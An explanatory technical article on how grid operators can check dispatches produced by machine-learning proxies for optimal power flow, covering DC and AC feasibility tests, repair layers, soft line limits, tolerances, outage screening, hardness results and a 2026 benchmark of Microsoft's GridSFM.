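# Checking learned grid dispatch: feasibility tests and optimality certificates

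## What must a grid operator know about a dispatch before using it?

An electricity grid's wires store almost no energy, so power plants must produce what consumers draw at every moment. A grid operator decides how much each plant produces. In much of the United States, the operator does this by solving an optimization problem every few minutes to meet demand at the lowest cost the equipment allows. The solution is a dispatch, a list of each generator's output in megawatts (MW) for one period. Researchers now also train machine-learning models that output a dispatch in milliseconds, with no optimization at the time of use. Along with the dispatch, an optimization solver returns evidence that no cheaper one exists and the numbers from which an electricity market derives its prices. A learned model provides these only if it is designed to.

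### The grid and its models

Engineers model a transmission grid as a network of buses connected by lines. A bus is roughly a substation where equipment connects. Transformers also link buses, and the models treat them much like lines. Generators feed power in at some buses, and demand, also called load, takes it out at others. Each generator has a maximum output, and each line has a maximum flow, above which it overheats. Real networks are large. *PGLearn* (Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2025), an open collection of more than ten million solved grid problems, includes a model of the US Midwest with 23,643 buses, 33,739 lines and transformers, and 5,646 generators.

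Economic dispatch is the problem of dividing demand among generators at the lowest cost. The Energy Policy Act of 2005, as quoted by the US Department of Energy (DOE), defines it as running power plants to serve consumers reliably at the lowest cost, within the operational limits of plants and transmission lines. PS-Wiki's *Economic Dispatch* reproduces the North American Electric Reliability Corporation's definition, which covers only generating units already "on line". Choosing which units to have on line, and when, is a separate problem called unit commitment. It is harder because each choice is yes or no, and because a large steam plant can take hours to start, so the operator has to choose ahead of time. The US markets overseen by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) mostly work on both timescales. A day-ahead market selects the cheapest mix of resources for each hour of the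 next day, and a real-time market updates the dispatch every few minutes as demand and wind differ from the forecast and breakdowns occur.

Physics determines how power spreads over the lines of a network, so the optimization has to include some of that physics. Least-cost dispatch with the network equations included is called optimal power flow (OPF). The AC model uses the full steady-state equations, which involve the voltage at every bus and reactive power. Reactive power does no useful work, but the grid needs it to maintain its voltages. Lecture notes from Texas A&M University (2025) list the constraints on a dispatch in this model: the balance of real and reactive power at each bus, line flow limits, voltage limits and each generator's reactive power limits. The equations are nonlinear, and an ordinary solver can stop at a solution that is cheaper than all nearby ones but not the cheapest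 overall.

The DC model is a linear approximation of alternating-current power flow. It holds every voltage magnitude at its nominal value, assumes that voltage angles differ only slightly across a line, and ignores both reactive power and the energy that lines lose as heat. Klamkin and colleagues write that it underlies most electricity markets, probably because it takes less computing time. Their samples took 19,196 processor-hours to solve with the AC model and 2,199 with the DC model.

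### Economic dispatch as a linear program

With the DC model, economic dispatch takes this form:

```
minimize    Σ c_g p_g                              total cost per hour
subject to  generation + inflow − outflow = d_i    at every bus i
            f_ij = b_ij (θ_i − θ_j)                on every line from i to j
            −F_ij ≤ f_ij ≤ F_ij                    on every line
            Pmin_g ≤ p_g ≤ Pmax_g                  for every generator g
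```

The unknowns are the output p_g of each generator, the flow f_ij on each line and the voltage angle θ_i at each bus, which measures how far the alternating voltage there is ahead of the voltage at a reference bus. The data are the cost c_g of a megawatt-hour from each generator, the demand d_i at each bus, the limits, and a constant b_ij for how readily each line conducts. The cost and all the constraints are linear in the unknowns, so this is a linear program, which solvers can solve to a true optimum even when it is very large. The linear program for the Midwest model has about 63,000 unknowns.

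Operators use more detailed versions of the linear program above. PJM, which runs the grid and the wholesale market in all or part of thirteen mostly eastern US states, includes reserve requirements (spare capacity in case a plant fails) and ramp rates, which limit how fast a generator can change its output (PJM, 2022). *Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) gives a simplified version of the problem that US operators solve every five minutes. It replaces the voltage angles with a table of factors for how much of each megawatt entering at a given bus ends up on each line. It also makes the line limits soft, as US operators do, so a dispatch may overload a line but incurs a steep penalty in the objective. A dispatch that overloads a line by 2 MW is therefore infeasible in the linear program above but can be feasible in the soft version.

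### A grid with two buses

The smallest grid that shows the difficulty has two buses and one line. Bus A has a generator that can produce up to 200 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour. Bus B has another 200 MW generator, at $50 per megawatt-hour, and all of the demand, 150 MW. The line between them carries at most 100 MW. Write p_A and p_B for the two outputs and f for the flow from A to B:

```
minimize    20 p_A + 50 p_B
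subject to  p_A − f = 0                            bus A
            p_B + f = 150                          bus B
            −100 ≤ f ≤ 100                         line
            0 ≤ p_A ≤ 200,   0 ≤ p_B ≤ 200         generators
```

The angles are left out because, with a single line, some pair of angles fits any flow. The line can carry only 100 MW, so generator A sends 100 MW and B makes the remaining 50 MW. This is the cheapest possible dispatch, at 100 × 20 + 50 × 50 = $4,500 an hour. If the line were large enough, A would serve everyone for $3,000 an hour.

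### Feasibility, cost and prices

Before using a dispatch for this grid, whatever its source, the operator must know whether it is feasible, meaning that it satisfies every constraint of the model. The operator must also know whether its cost is close to the lowest possible and what prices go with it.

A feasible dispatch can still cost far more than necessary. Taking 50 MW from A and 100 MW from B meets demand, leaves the line half empty and keeps both generators well within their limits, but it costs $6,000 an hour, a third more than the cheapest feasible dispatch. A low cost can also result from breaking a limit. Taking 105 MW from A and 45 MW from B costs $4,350 an hour, which is less than any feasible dispatch, but only because the line carries 5 MW over its limit. Klamkin and colleagues warn that comparing learned models on cost alone is unfair because their predicted solutions are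 often infeasible.

An operator that runs a market must also publish prices, but a dispatch lists only quantities. Generators and buyers settle their accounts at locational marginal prices (LMPs). The LMP at a bus is the cost of serving one more megawatt-hour there.

A conventional solver deals with all of this in one run. For a linear program that has a solution, it returns a dispatch that meets the constraints, up to a small numerical tolerance, and the dual variables, one number per constraint, which prove that the cost is minimal and determine the prices. Grid operators also get prices from an optimization, though not always from the same run as the dispatch. PJM does a dispatch run and then a separate pricing run, both of which minimize the cost of serving load and reserves, according to the PJM manual quoted in PS-Wiki's *Energy Market*. New York's grid operator is closer to the single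 run, since its tariff, in NYISO's *LBMP Calculation*, mostly bases real-time prices on the marginal costs that the dispatch program produces.

### What a learned proxy is

A learned proxy is a trained model that maps grid conditions straight to a dispatch, in place of a solver. This is plausible because operators repeatedly solve nearly the same problem. The grid changes slowly, so runs differ mainly in demand and in wind and solar output. On the two-bus grid, if only the demand at B varies, the correct dispatch is for A to produce everything up to 100 MW and B to produce the rest. Plotted against demand, each generator's output is a line with one kink. On a real grid, the rule has thousands of inputs and many kinks, which appear as transmission lines and generators reach their limits, and nobody can write it down. But it is still a function, and neural networks are good at approximating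 functions.

One way to train a proxy is to draw many sets of demands, have a solver find the cheapest dispatch for each, and adjust the proxy until its outputs are close to the solver's. Van Hentenryck reports experiments with 50,000 cases per grid, made by scaling all loads by a common factor between 0.8 and 1.2 and adding a little noise to each load. The common factor is important because it makes total demand vary. As Klamkin and colleagues point out, most earlier work varied each load independently, and over hundreds of loads such variations largely cancel. Total demand then barely changes, and a model trained on that data can only be expected to work in a narrow range.

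Training on solved cases has two drawbacks. First, solving the cases is slow, taking about 66 hours of computing for the 50,000 answers on a grid of 30,000 buses. Second, closeness to the right answer in megawatts is a poor measure of what the operator cares about. On the two-bus grid, 95 and 55 MW is as far from the right answer as 105 and 45 MW, so a training signal based only on distance scores them equally, even though the first wastes some money and the second overloads the line.

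The alternative is to train directly on cost. No solved cases are necessary, since the cost of any dispatch is easy to compute; the developers adjust the network until the average cost over many sets of demands is as low as they can get it. Left at that, the network would learn to switch everything off, because a generator that produces nothing costs nothing. So the developers have to impose the constraints in some other way. Van Hentenryck's model has a repair layer after the network, a fixed calculation that shifts the outputs until generation equals demand and reserves suffice, and its training cost includes a charge for overloaded lines. (Van Hentenryck reserves the term "optimization proxy" for models that do end in a feasible answer. Klamkin and colleagues apply it to any model that predicts the solution of an optimization problem.)

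A proxy is faster than a solver, but how much that helps depends on the use. In Van Hentenryck's tests, the commercial solver Gurobi took 13 milliseconds on average for a 300-bus grid and 4.7 seconds for the 30,000-bus grid. The proxy handled a batch of 256 cases of the larger grid in about 12 milliseconds on a graphics processor. A proxy helps more with simulation than with a single dispatch, because 4.7 seconds already fits easily into a five-minute cycle, at least for this simplified problem. Simulating one scenario of demand and weather over the next 24 hours takes 288 dispatches, one every five minutes, which a solver completes in about 15 minutes and a proxy in about 5 seconds. An operator who wants a live estimate of the risk of shortages or overloads needs thousands of such scenarios.

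A proxy normally returns only the dispatch, partly because of its training data. OPFData, another large public collection of solved cases, contains no dual variables, as Klamkin and colleagues note, so a model trained on it has no examples of them to learn from. Design is also a reason, since Van Hentenryck obtains dual variables from a second, separately trained network. Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, who build these models, describe them as "only heuristics" compared with solvers, which have "stronger guarantees".

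Suppose a proxy for the two-bus grid returns 95 MW for A and 55 MW for B. This dispatch costs 95 × 20 + 55 × 50 = $4,650 an hour, which is $150 above the minimum of $4,500. The operator can calculate the $4,650 from the proxy's output, but doesn't know the minimum because they used the proxy to avoid solving the problem.

### How grid operators use AI now

Operators and utilities mostly describe using AI for work other than dispatch. PJM and Google's Tapestry project have deployed HyperQ, a tool that reads applications from developers who want to connect new power plants and flags problems such as missing proof that a developer controls the site. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, is working with MIT on machine learning for the same stage of planning. Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility in South Carolina, plans to use AI for weather, load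 and financial forecasts, according to *Santee Cooper partners with Google in shift toward AI-driven forecasting* (DiGangi, 2026). The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is closer to dispatch, since it funds tools that help manage grid operations and support operators in real time, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026).

"We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid," PJM's chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), wrote on October 19 in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, adding that the operator's discretion matters more than ever. Khan does see a major role for AI in better tools for planning outages, forecasting and judging how well power plants follow their dispatch. On those terms, a learned proxy could advise an operator, who would need grounds for accepting or rejecting its output. Such grounds are scarce for AI in this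 industry. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) reports that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use, and cites an expert's view that most utilities could not trace what an AI system had read or why it acted as it did. An operator can, however, check a dispatch without knowing how the model produced it, by putting the numbers into the grid's equations.

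## How is a dispatch checked for feasibility, and what does the check cost?

With the DC model, checking a dispatch takes only arithmetic. The operator's software compares each generator's output with its minimum and maximum, then adds up the outputs and compares the sum with total demand. Next, it calculates the flow the dispatch would produce on each line and compares it with the line's limit. A dispatch that passes every comparison is feasible in the model, but the test cannot catch errors in the model's data, such as a wrong line rating.

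### From outputs to line flows

The flows have to be calculated, because a dispatch lists only the power entering the grid at each bus. From there, power spreads over all the available paths, with more on the paths that conduct more readily. In the DC model this spreading is linear, so the table of power transfer distribution factors (PTDFs) that US operators use can describe it. Each PTDF is the share of a megawatt that flows over a given line when the megawatt is sent from a given bus to an agreed reference bus.

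In a simple example, three buses A, B and C are joined in a triangle by identical lines, with B as the reference. Power sent from A to B splits between the direct line and the path through C. The path through C is twice as long and conducts half as readily, so it carries one third of the power and the direct line carries two thirds. If A produces 90 MW, C produces 60 MW and B consumes all 150 MW, the line from A to B carries 2/3 × 90 + 1/3 × 60 = 80 MW. By the same reasoning, the line from C to B carries 70 MW and the line from A to C carries 10 MW.

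For a larger grid, Tekeler, Chevalier and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation*, derive the table from the DC equations by eliminating the voltage angles:

```
net injections    q = (Eᵀ Y E) θ
line flows        f = Y E θ
therefore         f = Y E (Eᵀ Y E)⁻¹ q  =  Φ q
```

Here q is generation minus demand at each bus other than the reference, and θ holds the voltage angles at the same buses. E records which buses each line joins, and Y is a diagonal matrix of the line constants b_ij. Φ is the table of factors. Inverting the matrix takes the most computation, but the software does it once for each network layout and reuses the result until a line goes out of service or comes back.

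On the two-bus grid, with B as the reference, the factor for the single line is 1 at bus A and 0 at bus B. The proxy's proposal of 95 MW from A and 55 MW from B keeps both generators between 0 and 200 MW and meets the 150 MW of demand. It puts 1 × 95 + 0 × (55 − 150) = 95 MW on the line, which is within the 100 MW limit, so the proposal is feasible. The cheaper dispatch of 105 MW from A and 45 MW from B also satisfies the generator limits and meets demand, but it is infeasible because it would put 105 MW on the line.

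The software cannot skip the balance test. If the proxy had returned 95 and 30 MW, the formula would still give a flow of 95 MW, because the factor at B is zero and a shortfall there doesn't change the result. The shortage shows up only in the sum, which is 125 MW against a demand of 150 MW.

### What the DC check costs

One of the test grids in Chen, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2023), *End-to-End Feasible Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Economic Dispatch*, has 9,241 buses, 16,049 lines and 1,445 generators. Each generator can affect the flow on each line, so computing the generators' contribution to the flows takes 16,049 × 1,445 multiplications, or about 23.2 million. The same grid has 4,895 loads, according to Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025), *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, and computing their contribution takes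 about 78.6 million more. The loads' contribution does not depend on the dispatch, so the software can compute it once the demands are available and reuse it for every dispatch it checks with those demands.

A processor core that does two or three billion multiplications a second needs about 10 milliseconds for the generator part. Chen and colleagues solved the same case with Gurobi in 0.9 seconds on average, also on one core, so checking is roughly a hundred times faster than solving. Graphics processors do this kind of arithmetic much faster. On one, Klamkin and colleagues ran 240,000 cases of this grid in 0.64 seconds, including the neural networks, the repair step and the cost calculation. The cost includes a charge for overloads, so calculating it requires the flow on every line.

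The check takes even less computation if the model returns the voltage angles as well as the dispatch, because the software no longer has to work out how the power spreads. Each flow is then b_ij (θ_i − θ_j), which takes one multiplication per line, or 16,049 in all. After that, the software only has to confirm that the flows balance at every bus.

Fast solvers have this check built in. The baseline solver used by Klamkin and colleagues first finds the cheapest dispatch without line limits. It then computes every flow from the PTDF table, adds the limits that the dispatch breaks, and solves again, repeating until no line is overloaded. Few lines on a real grid are at their limits at once, so the solver never has to add most of the limits. On the 9,241-bus case, this was about 250 times faster than solving the whole problem with voltage angles.

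### Checking a complete AC state

How to check an answer against the AC model depends on how much the learned model returns.

Some models return a complete state, meaning the voltage magnitude and angle at every bus along with the real and reactive output of every generator. Nothing then remains to be solved. The software computes from the voltages how much power would leave each bus over its lines, and compares that with the claimed generation minus the demand. Whatever is left over is the power mismatch. Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour (2026), in *Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow*, who tested a Microsoft model called GridSFM in this way, use this formula for bus k:

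```
ΔS_k = S_gen,k − S_load,k − S_base · V_k · ( Σ_m Y_km V_m )*
```

All the quantities except S_base are complex numbers. V_k combines the magnitude and angle of the voltage at bus k, and Y_km describes the connection between buses k and m. The sum is the current flowing from bus k into the network. Multiplying the voltage by the complex conjugate of the current (marked by the asterisk) gives power. Engineers usually express voltages "per unit", as multiples of a nominal value. S_base, here 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA), converts the resulting power back to physical units. The real part of ΔS_k is the mismatch in megawatts, and the imaginary part is the mismatch in megavars (Mvar), the unit of reactive power.

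Suppose the line of the two-bus grid has no resistance and a reactance of 0.1 per unit, both voltages are at their nominal value, and B's load draws no reactive power. The line then carries 1,000 × sin(θ_A − θ_B) MW. A model returns 95 MW for A, 55 MW for B, no reactive output, and an angle difference of 5 degrees. At 5 degrees the line carries only 87.2 MW, so bus A has 7.8 MW too much and bus B has 7.8 MW too little. Each bus is also short 3.8 Mvar, because the line absorbs reactive power and the model's solution supplies none.

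The grid cannot be in that state. The generators' real-power settings may still be feasible, though, since an angle difference of 5.45 degrees would produce a flow of exactly 95 MW. Current models often leave large mismatches. A large mismatch proves that the claimed state is wrong, but it doesn't settle whether other voltages would work with the same dispatch.

Each bus connects directly to only a few others, so most of the Y_km are zero. For the 9,241-bus case, the sums contain at most 9,241 + 2 × 16,049 = 41,339 non-zero terms. Checking a full AC state therefore needs far less arithmetic than the DC check with PTDFs, even though the AC equations are harder to solve.

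The software must also test the state against the equipment limits. Kemabonta and colleagues compute each line's loading from the apparent power at whichever end carries more. Apparent power combines real and reactive power, as √(P² + Q²), which is one reason a dispatch that passes the DC check can fail the AC one. If the two-bus line carried 35 Mvar as well as its 95 MW, its loading would be 101 MVA, over a limit of 100 MVA.

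### Checking generator settings alone

A plain dispatch does not include voltages. Finding them requires solving the power-flow problem, which means calculating the voltages and flows that result from the generator settings and demands.

*A Sufficient Condition for Power Flow Insolvability* (Molzahn, Lesieutre and DeMarco, 2012) describes the usual way to set up the power flow problem. At a load bus, the real and reactive power are fixed and the voltage is unknown. At a generator bus, the real power and the voltage magnitude are fixed, and the reactive output is whatever is needed to hold that voltage. One generator bus, the slack bus, has a fixed voltage and produces whatever real and reactive power the rest of the solution requires. A slack bus is needed because the line losses aren't known until the flows are.

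Newton's method is the standard way to solve the equations. Starting from a guess at the voltages, the software linearizes the equations at that point, solves the resulting linear system to update the voltages, and recomputes the mismatches. It repeats these steps until the largest mismatch is below a tolerance. It can check the load-bus voltages, line loading and generators' reactive output against their limits only after this process has converged. It must also check the slack generator, whose real output may exceed its maximum.

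The tests apply to a slightly different operating point from the one the model proposed. If the two-bus line has a resistance of 0.01 per unit, sending 95 MW to B loses about 0.9 MW, so with A as the slack bus, the solution has A producing 95.9 MW. Stiasny and Cremer (2026), in *Residual Power Flow for Neural Solvers*, object to this arrangement for learned models in particular. When a model predicts the voltages with some error, the slack bus and the generator buses absorb part of the error by changing the generators' outputs. Only some of the equations then hold exactly, and no single number measures how far the answer is from feasible. They propose dropping the bus types and adding up the squared violations of Kirchhoff's laws over the whole network. (Kirchhoff's laws require the currents at each bus and the voltage differences around each loop to sum to zero.) A total of zero means the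 state satisfies the power-flow equations. So far they have tried this on a nine-bus grid.

### When Newton's method fails

When Newton's method fails to converge, the dispatch may still be feasible, so Molzahn and colleagues call this an "indeterminate outcome". The method is only sure to converge from a starting point close enough to a solution. The equations can have a great many solutions, each with its own region of starting points that lead to it, and the boundaries between these regions can be very intricate.

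Newton's method can fail because no solution exists or because it misses one that does, and both happen on small test grids. *A Theory of Solvability for Lossless Power Flow Equations* (2017) tests the method on a standard 118-bus grid with a known solution, using 1,000 random starting voltages for each size of perturbation. The method failed more often as the starting voltages moved further from nominal, with some runs diverging and others converging to a different, low-voltage solution. In *Evaluating Feasibility within Power Flow* (2018), the method diverges on an 11-bus grid because no solution exists, although there is one at 99.82% of the same load. Divergence alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a solution exists, or how close an unsolvable case is to having one.

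Sometimes it can be proved that no solution exists. Molzahn and colleagues let the fixed voltages rise and fall together and compute a lower limit on the voltages needed to deliver the specified power. If that limit is above the specified voltages, the original equations have no solution, but if it is below, the test is inconclusive. Studies that need a label for every case often rely on weaker evidence. Kemabonta and colleagues counted a case as infeasible when their optimization solver failed to converge, and described this as a proxy.

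An operator deciding whether to accept a learned dispatch can tolerate the ambiguity, because they can reject any dispatch whose power flow does not converge and send the case to a conventional solver. The operator will sometimes reject a good dispatch this way, which takes extra time but does not endanger the grid.

### Why finding a feasible point can be hard

In the DC model, finding a feasible dispatch means solving a linear program, which is slower than checking a dispatch but still easy. With AC physics, finding one can be far slower than checking one. Computer scientists call a problem NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. They know of no such method, and most doubt that one exists.

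Lehmann, Grastien and Van Hentenryck (2014), in *AC-Feasibility on Tree Networks is NP-Hard*, prove that deciding whether any dispatch can meet a given demand is NP-hard even on networks without loops. They start from the subset-sum problem, which is deciding whether some of a given set of whole numbers add up to a target. For each number, they connect one generator to a central load by a line whose capacity is proportional to the number. The load needs real and reactive power in a particular ratio, and a line in use delivers that ratio only at its maximum angle difference. At smaller differences the ratio is always off in the same direction, so errors on different lines cannot cancel, and every line must be either idle or full. With the numbers 3, 5 and 8, a target of 11 is feasible because the lines for 3 and 8 can run full while the line for 5 stays idle, but no dispatch meets a target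 of 12.

Subset-sum is hard only when the numbers are large. Bienstock and Verma (2015), in *Strong NP-hardness of AC power flows feasibility*, show that for networks with loops, the feasibility problem is hard even when the numbers are small, using a model with no line losses. They design a five-bus network that can carry either a little power or a lot, but no amount in between, and connect copies of it so that the two levels represent false and true in a logic puzzle. A feasible flow then corresponds to a solution of the puzzle. Their problem fixes the net generation at every bus and leaves only the flows and angles unknown. So even when the dispatch is given, it can be hard to work out whether it has acceptable voltages, which the check of generator settings tries to do, and only the check of a complete state is certain to be quick.

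Molzahn and colleagues point out that engineers routinely solve power-flow problems with tens or hundreds of thousands of unknowns. NP-hardness concerns the worst case over all possible networks, and both proofs use networks built for the purpose. The tree result also assumes that voltage magnitudes are fixed or confined to a very narrow range. Lehmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which efficient methods are exact on tree networks if the voltage limits are relaxed or loads may receive more power than their demand. The hardness results have little relevance to a single fixed grid under ordinary demand.

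The results do rule out a fast procedure that finds an AC-feasible point on every network that has one, unless every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. A trained neural network is a fast procedure, so a general-purpose AC model will need a feasibility check on its output and a fallback method, however well it is trained.

### Building feasibility into the model

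For the DC model, developers can guarantee some of the constraints in advance. The repair layer of Chen and colleagues is the standard example. Their network ends in a function that keeps every generator between zero and its maximum output p̄. If the total P falls short of the demand D, the layer raises every generator by the same fraction of its unused capacity. If there is too much power, it lowers every generator by the same fraction of its output:

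```
if P < D:    p_new = p + η (p̄ − p),    η = (D − P) / (P̄ − P)
if P ≥ D:    p_new = p − η p,           η = (P − D) / P
```

As long as demand D lies between zero and the total capacity P̄, the fraction η is between 0 and 1, so each new output lies between the old one and a limit. The new outputs add up to exactly D. A dispatch that already balances passes through unchanged. Klamkin and colleagues use the same layer with minimum outputs above zero.

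A second layer in the same model adjusts the dispatch to meet the reserve requirement. Each generator has a limit on how much reserve it can hold, and one running near full output has little spare capacity to hold as reserve. The layer shifts production from such generators to those that can produce more without losing reserve. Suppose two 100 MW generators can each hold at most 50 MW in reserve, with a demand of 110 MW and a reserve requirement of 80 MW. A prediction of 15 and 95 MW leaves only 50 + 5 = 55 MW of reserve. The layer changes it to 40 and 70 MW, which leaves 50 + 30 = 80 MW. Chen and colleagues prove that if this procedure cannot reach the requirement, no dispatch can.

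The balance repair took 2.4 microseconds on the 9,241-bus case, while using optimization to find the closest dispatch that meets the same constraints took 6.9 milliseconds. The repair layer is also simple enough for the developers to train the network through it, so the network learns to produce outputs that are good after repair.

Neither layer deals with line limits. On the two-bus grid, suppose the network returns 98 MW for A and 2 MW for B. The total is 50 MW short and unused capacity is 300 MW, so η is 1/6. The repair raises A by 17 MW to 115 MW and B by 33 MW to 35 MW. Supply then matches demand, but the line, which was within its limit before the repair, is now 15 MW over it.

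### Soft limits

This output is a terrible dispatch, but Chen and colleagues can still call it feasible because their line limits are soft. They charge $1,500 per megawatt of overload, based on the penalty used by MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States. The dispatch of 115 and 35 MW costs $4,050 an hour to produce and $22,500 in penalties.

Operators soften the limits so that the problem has an answer even when no dispatch can respect them all. If generator B could produce only 40 MW, the two-bus grid would have no feasible dispatch under hard limits, since at most 100 MW can come over the line. The soft version returns 110 and 40 MW, and the operator can see that the line is overloaded by 10 MW.

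Some formulations make even the power balance at each bus soft. In the one that Tekeler and colleagues take from a US government competition on grid optimization, only the generator limits and the range of flexible demand are hard, so almost any dispatch is feasible. A report that a model's outputs are "100% feasible" therefore means little without a list of the hard constraints, and an operator who wants to avoid overloads must check the flows separately.

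### Tolerances

Even a hard constraint comes with a tolerance. Computers round, and with AC physics exact equality is usually impossible anyway. For example, the angle that carries 95 MW over the two-bus line has infinitely many decimals, so any angle a model outputs leaves some mismatch. Because solutions may involve irrational numbers, Bienstock and Verma also cannot show that every feasible AC case has a short exact proof, but they conjecture that a short proof exists if small errors are allowed.

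Tolerances vary widely. Chen and colleagues accept violations up to 0.0001 per unit, or 0.01 MW on the usual 100 MVA base, and note that this is 100 times looser than the default in optimization solvers. Kemabonta and colleagues set their main solver's tolerance at 10⁻⁸ but let a predicted line flow exceed its limit by 0.1% before counting a violation. They report the size of the power mismatch without setting a threshold for it.

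A tolerance of 0.01 MW is harmless to the grid. On the two-bus grid, exceeding the line limit by that much would save 30 cents an hour. But the tolerance can be too small for single precision, which neural networks usually use and which keeps about seven significant digits. Total demand in the 9,241-bus case is around 312,000 MW, and neighboring single-precision numbers of that size are about 0.03 MW apart, so a check with a tolerance of 0.01 MW has to use higher precision than the network.

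### Checking for outages

Operators also want the grid to survive the sudden loss of any single line or generator, so a dispatch has to be acceptable now and after each such outage. In the triangle example, suppose every line can carry 100 MW. The flows of 80, 70 and 10 MW are all within limits. If the line from A to B fails, its 80 MW moves to the path through C, and the line from C to B is overloaded at 150 MW.

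In the DC model, the flows after an outage can be calculated from the flows before it. *Changes in Cascading Failure Risk with Generator Dispatch Method and System Load* (2013) does this with a table of line outage distribution factors. Each factor gives the share of a failed line's flow that moves to another line, and adding that share to the other line's old flow gives its new flow. Tekeler and colleagues save the same computation with a formula that updates the inverted matrix when one line is removed, instead of inverting the matrix again for every outage. The formula divides by zero when an outage splits the grid in two, such as the loss of the only line in the two-bus grid, so these outages need separate treatment.

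According to *Fast Security-Constrained Optimal Power Flow through Low-Impact and Redundancy Screening* (2019), checking a grid with L lines in normal operation and under every single-line outage takes 2L(L + 1) inequalities. For the 9,241-bus case, that is about 515 million, up from 32,098 without outages. The arithmetic grows less steeply because each post-outage flow takes one multiplication, given the normal flows and the table of outage factors. That is about 258 million multiplications in total, roughly eleven times the work of the basic check. Many of the inequalities are redundant.

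Finding a dispatch that satisfies all of them is much harder than checking one. Tekeler and colleagues worked with cases of up to 8,316 buses and 6,289 outages, but Gurobi ran into memory problems on cases larger than 617 buses when given the full set of outages. A common remedy is to solve the problem without outages, check the answer, add the outage limits it violates and repeat.

The AC model has no such shortcut for exact flows, so each outage needs its own power-flow solution. These solutions are independent, so many processors can share the work. PNNL, a US national laboratory, reports solving a million double outages on a model of the western North American grid within half a minute, using 10,240 processor cores. That is about 0.3 core-seconds per outage. At that rate, checking a dispatch against 10,000 single outages would take one core about 50 minutes, or 200 cores about 15 seconds.

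## Do learned dispatch models pass the feasibility checks?

In the DC model, a repair layer can guarantee that a learned dispatch meets demand and respects the generator limits, which leaves mainly the line limits to check. A model that predicts a complete AC state also has to balance real and reactive power at every bus. In a 2026 benchmark, Microsoft's GridSFM typically missed that balance by tens or hundreds of megawatts at the worst bus.

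### The GridSFM benchmark

Microsoft's GridSFM-Open is a neural network with about 15 million parameters, trained on roughly 540,000 scenarios from 54 grids so that it can handle many different grids. In November 2026, Kemabonta and colleagues published a test of version 1.1.0 on two synthetic grids, one covering the area of Texas (2,000 buses) and one covering South Carolina (500 buses). They ran the model as released ("zero-shot") and after fine-tuning, which is further training on solved scenarios from the same grid. Each grid had 500 scenarios with changes in demand or renewable output, outages, reduced line ratings, or a combination of these. The cost gap in the table is the difference, in either direction, between the cost of the predicted dispatch and that of the solution found by Ipopt, a standard solver for nonlinear problems.

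| Grid | Fine-tuning scenarios | Median cost gap | Median worst-bus mismatch | Cases with an overloaded line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0 | 5.36% | 648 MW, 1,641 Mvar | 100% |
| Texas | 10 | 0.87% | 164 MW, 534 Mvar | 99.8% |
| Texas | 100 | 0.44% | 89 MW, 197 Mvar | 24.1% |
| Texas | 1,000 | 1.36% | 56 MW, 182 Mvar | 17.9% |
| South Carolina | 0 | 46.0% | 325 MW, 872 Mvar | 100% |
| South Carolina | 10 | 4.51% | 166 MW, 433 Mvar | 100% |
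| South Carolina | 100 | 8.56% | 59 MW, 60 Mvar | 100% |
| South Carolina | 1,000 | 1.08% | 56 MW, 28 Mvar | 100% |

The model with the lowest cost gap on the Texas grid, 0.44%, still left 89 MW unaccounted for at its worst bus in the median case, and it overloaded at least one line in 24.1% of cases. On the South Carolina grid, every version of the model overloaded at least one line in every case, and even the version with the most fine-tuning overloaded 32 lines in the median case. All the predictions stayed within the voltage, angle and generator limits, so a check of those limits alone would have passed every one.

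Ipopt and a second conventional solver left mismatches below 0.001 MW. A third, PIPS, exceeded line ratings in 98.8% of the South Carolina cases, so the check is worth running on conventional solvers too.

The mismatch fell steadily with more fine-tuning, but the cost gap did not. Kemabonta and colleagues attribute this to differences in how they selected the final version of each model. For example, a different choice of 100 training scenarios for South Carolina gave a gap of 2.19% instead of 8.56%. Some test scenarios, 24 for Texas and 91 for South Carolina, were identical to scenarios generated for fine-tuning, but excluding them changed each median cost gap by at most 0.31 percentage points. The researchers also don't know whether Microsoft had already trained the model on these two grids. Either kind of overlap would more likely improve the model's results than worsen them. The larger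 limitation is that two synthetic grids may not represent others.

*GridSFM* (Bhan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design in which the network predicts only the generators' real outputs and voltages, and a power-flow solver computes the rest. Power therefore balances at every bus whenever the solver converges, but line flows and reactive outputs can still exceed their limits. The developers say the design doesn't guarantee an exactly feasible answer.

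### Why a small cost gap can mislead

Suppose a model for the two-bus grid returns 50 MW from A and 70 MW from B. This dispatch costs 50 × 20 + 70 × 50 = $4,500 an hour, which equals the minimum, so its cost gap is zero. But it supplies only 120 MW to a load of 150 MW. The nearest feasible dispatch is 65 MW from A and 85 MW from B, which costs $5,550 an hour, or 23% more than the minimum.

An infeasible point can even cost less than the true optimum, like the dispatch of 105 and 45 MW that overloads the line. Bhan and colleagues derive a limit on how much less, which holds near an optimum x\*:

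```
cost(x)  ≥  cost(x*)  −  L × (distance from x to the feasible set)
```

L is the steepest rate at which the cost changes in that neighborhood. The further a prediction is from feasible, the more its cost can understate the cost of a usable dispatch.

Cost comparisons are therefore more informative after the predictions have been made feasible. Bhan and colleagues used Ipopt to find an AC-feasible point near each prediction. On a 2,000-bus Texas grid, the repaired dispatches cost 0.67% more than the optimum for GridSFM and 65.8% more for a Linux Foundation model that its developers had not tuned to that grid.

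### The model's own infeasibility flag

GridSFM also outputs a score for whether a scenario has any feasible solution. An operator could use it to spot infeasible scenarios without running a solver. Microsoft's *Grid Small Foundation Model (GridSFM)* (2026), the model's public documentation, reports that the score correctly classifies about 93% of feasible scenarios and 94% of infeasible ones.

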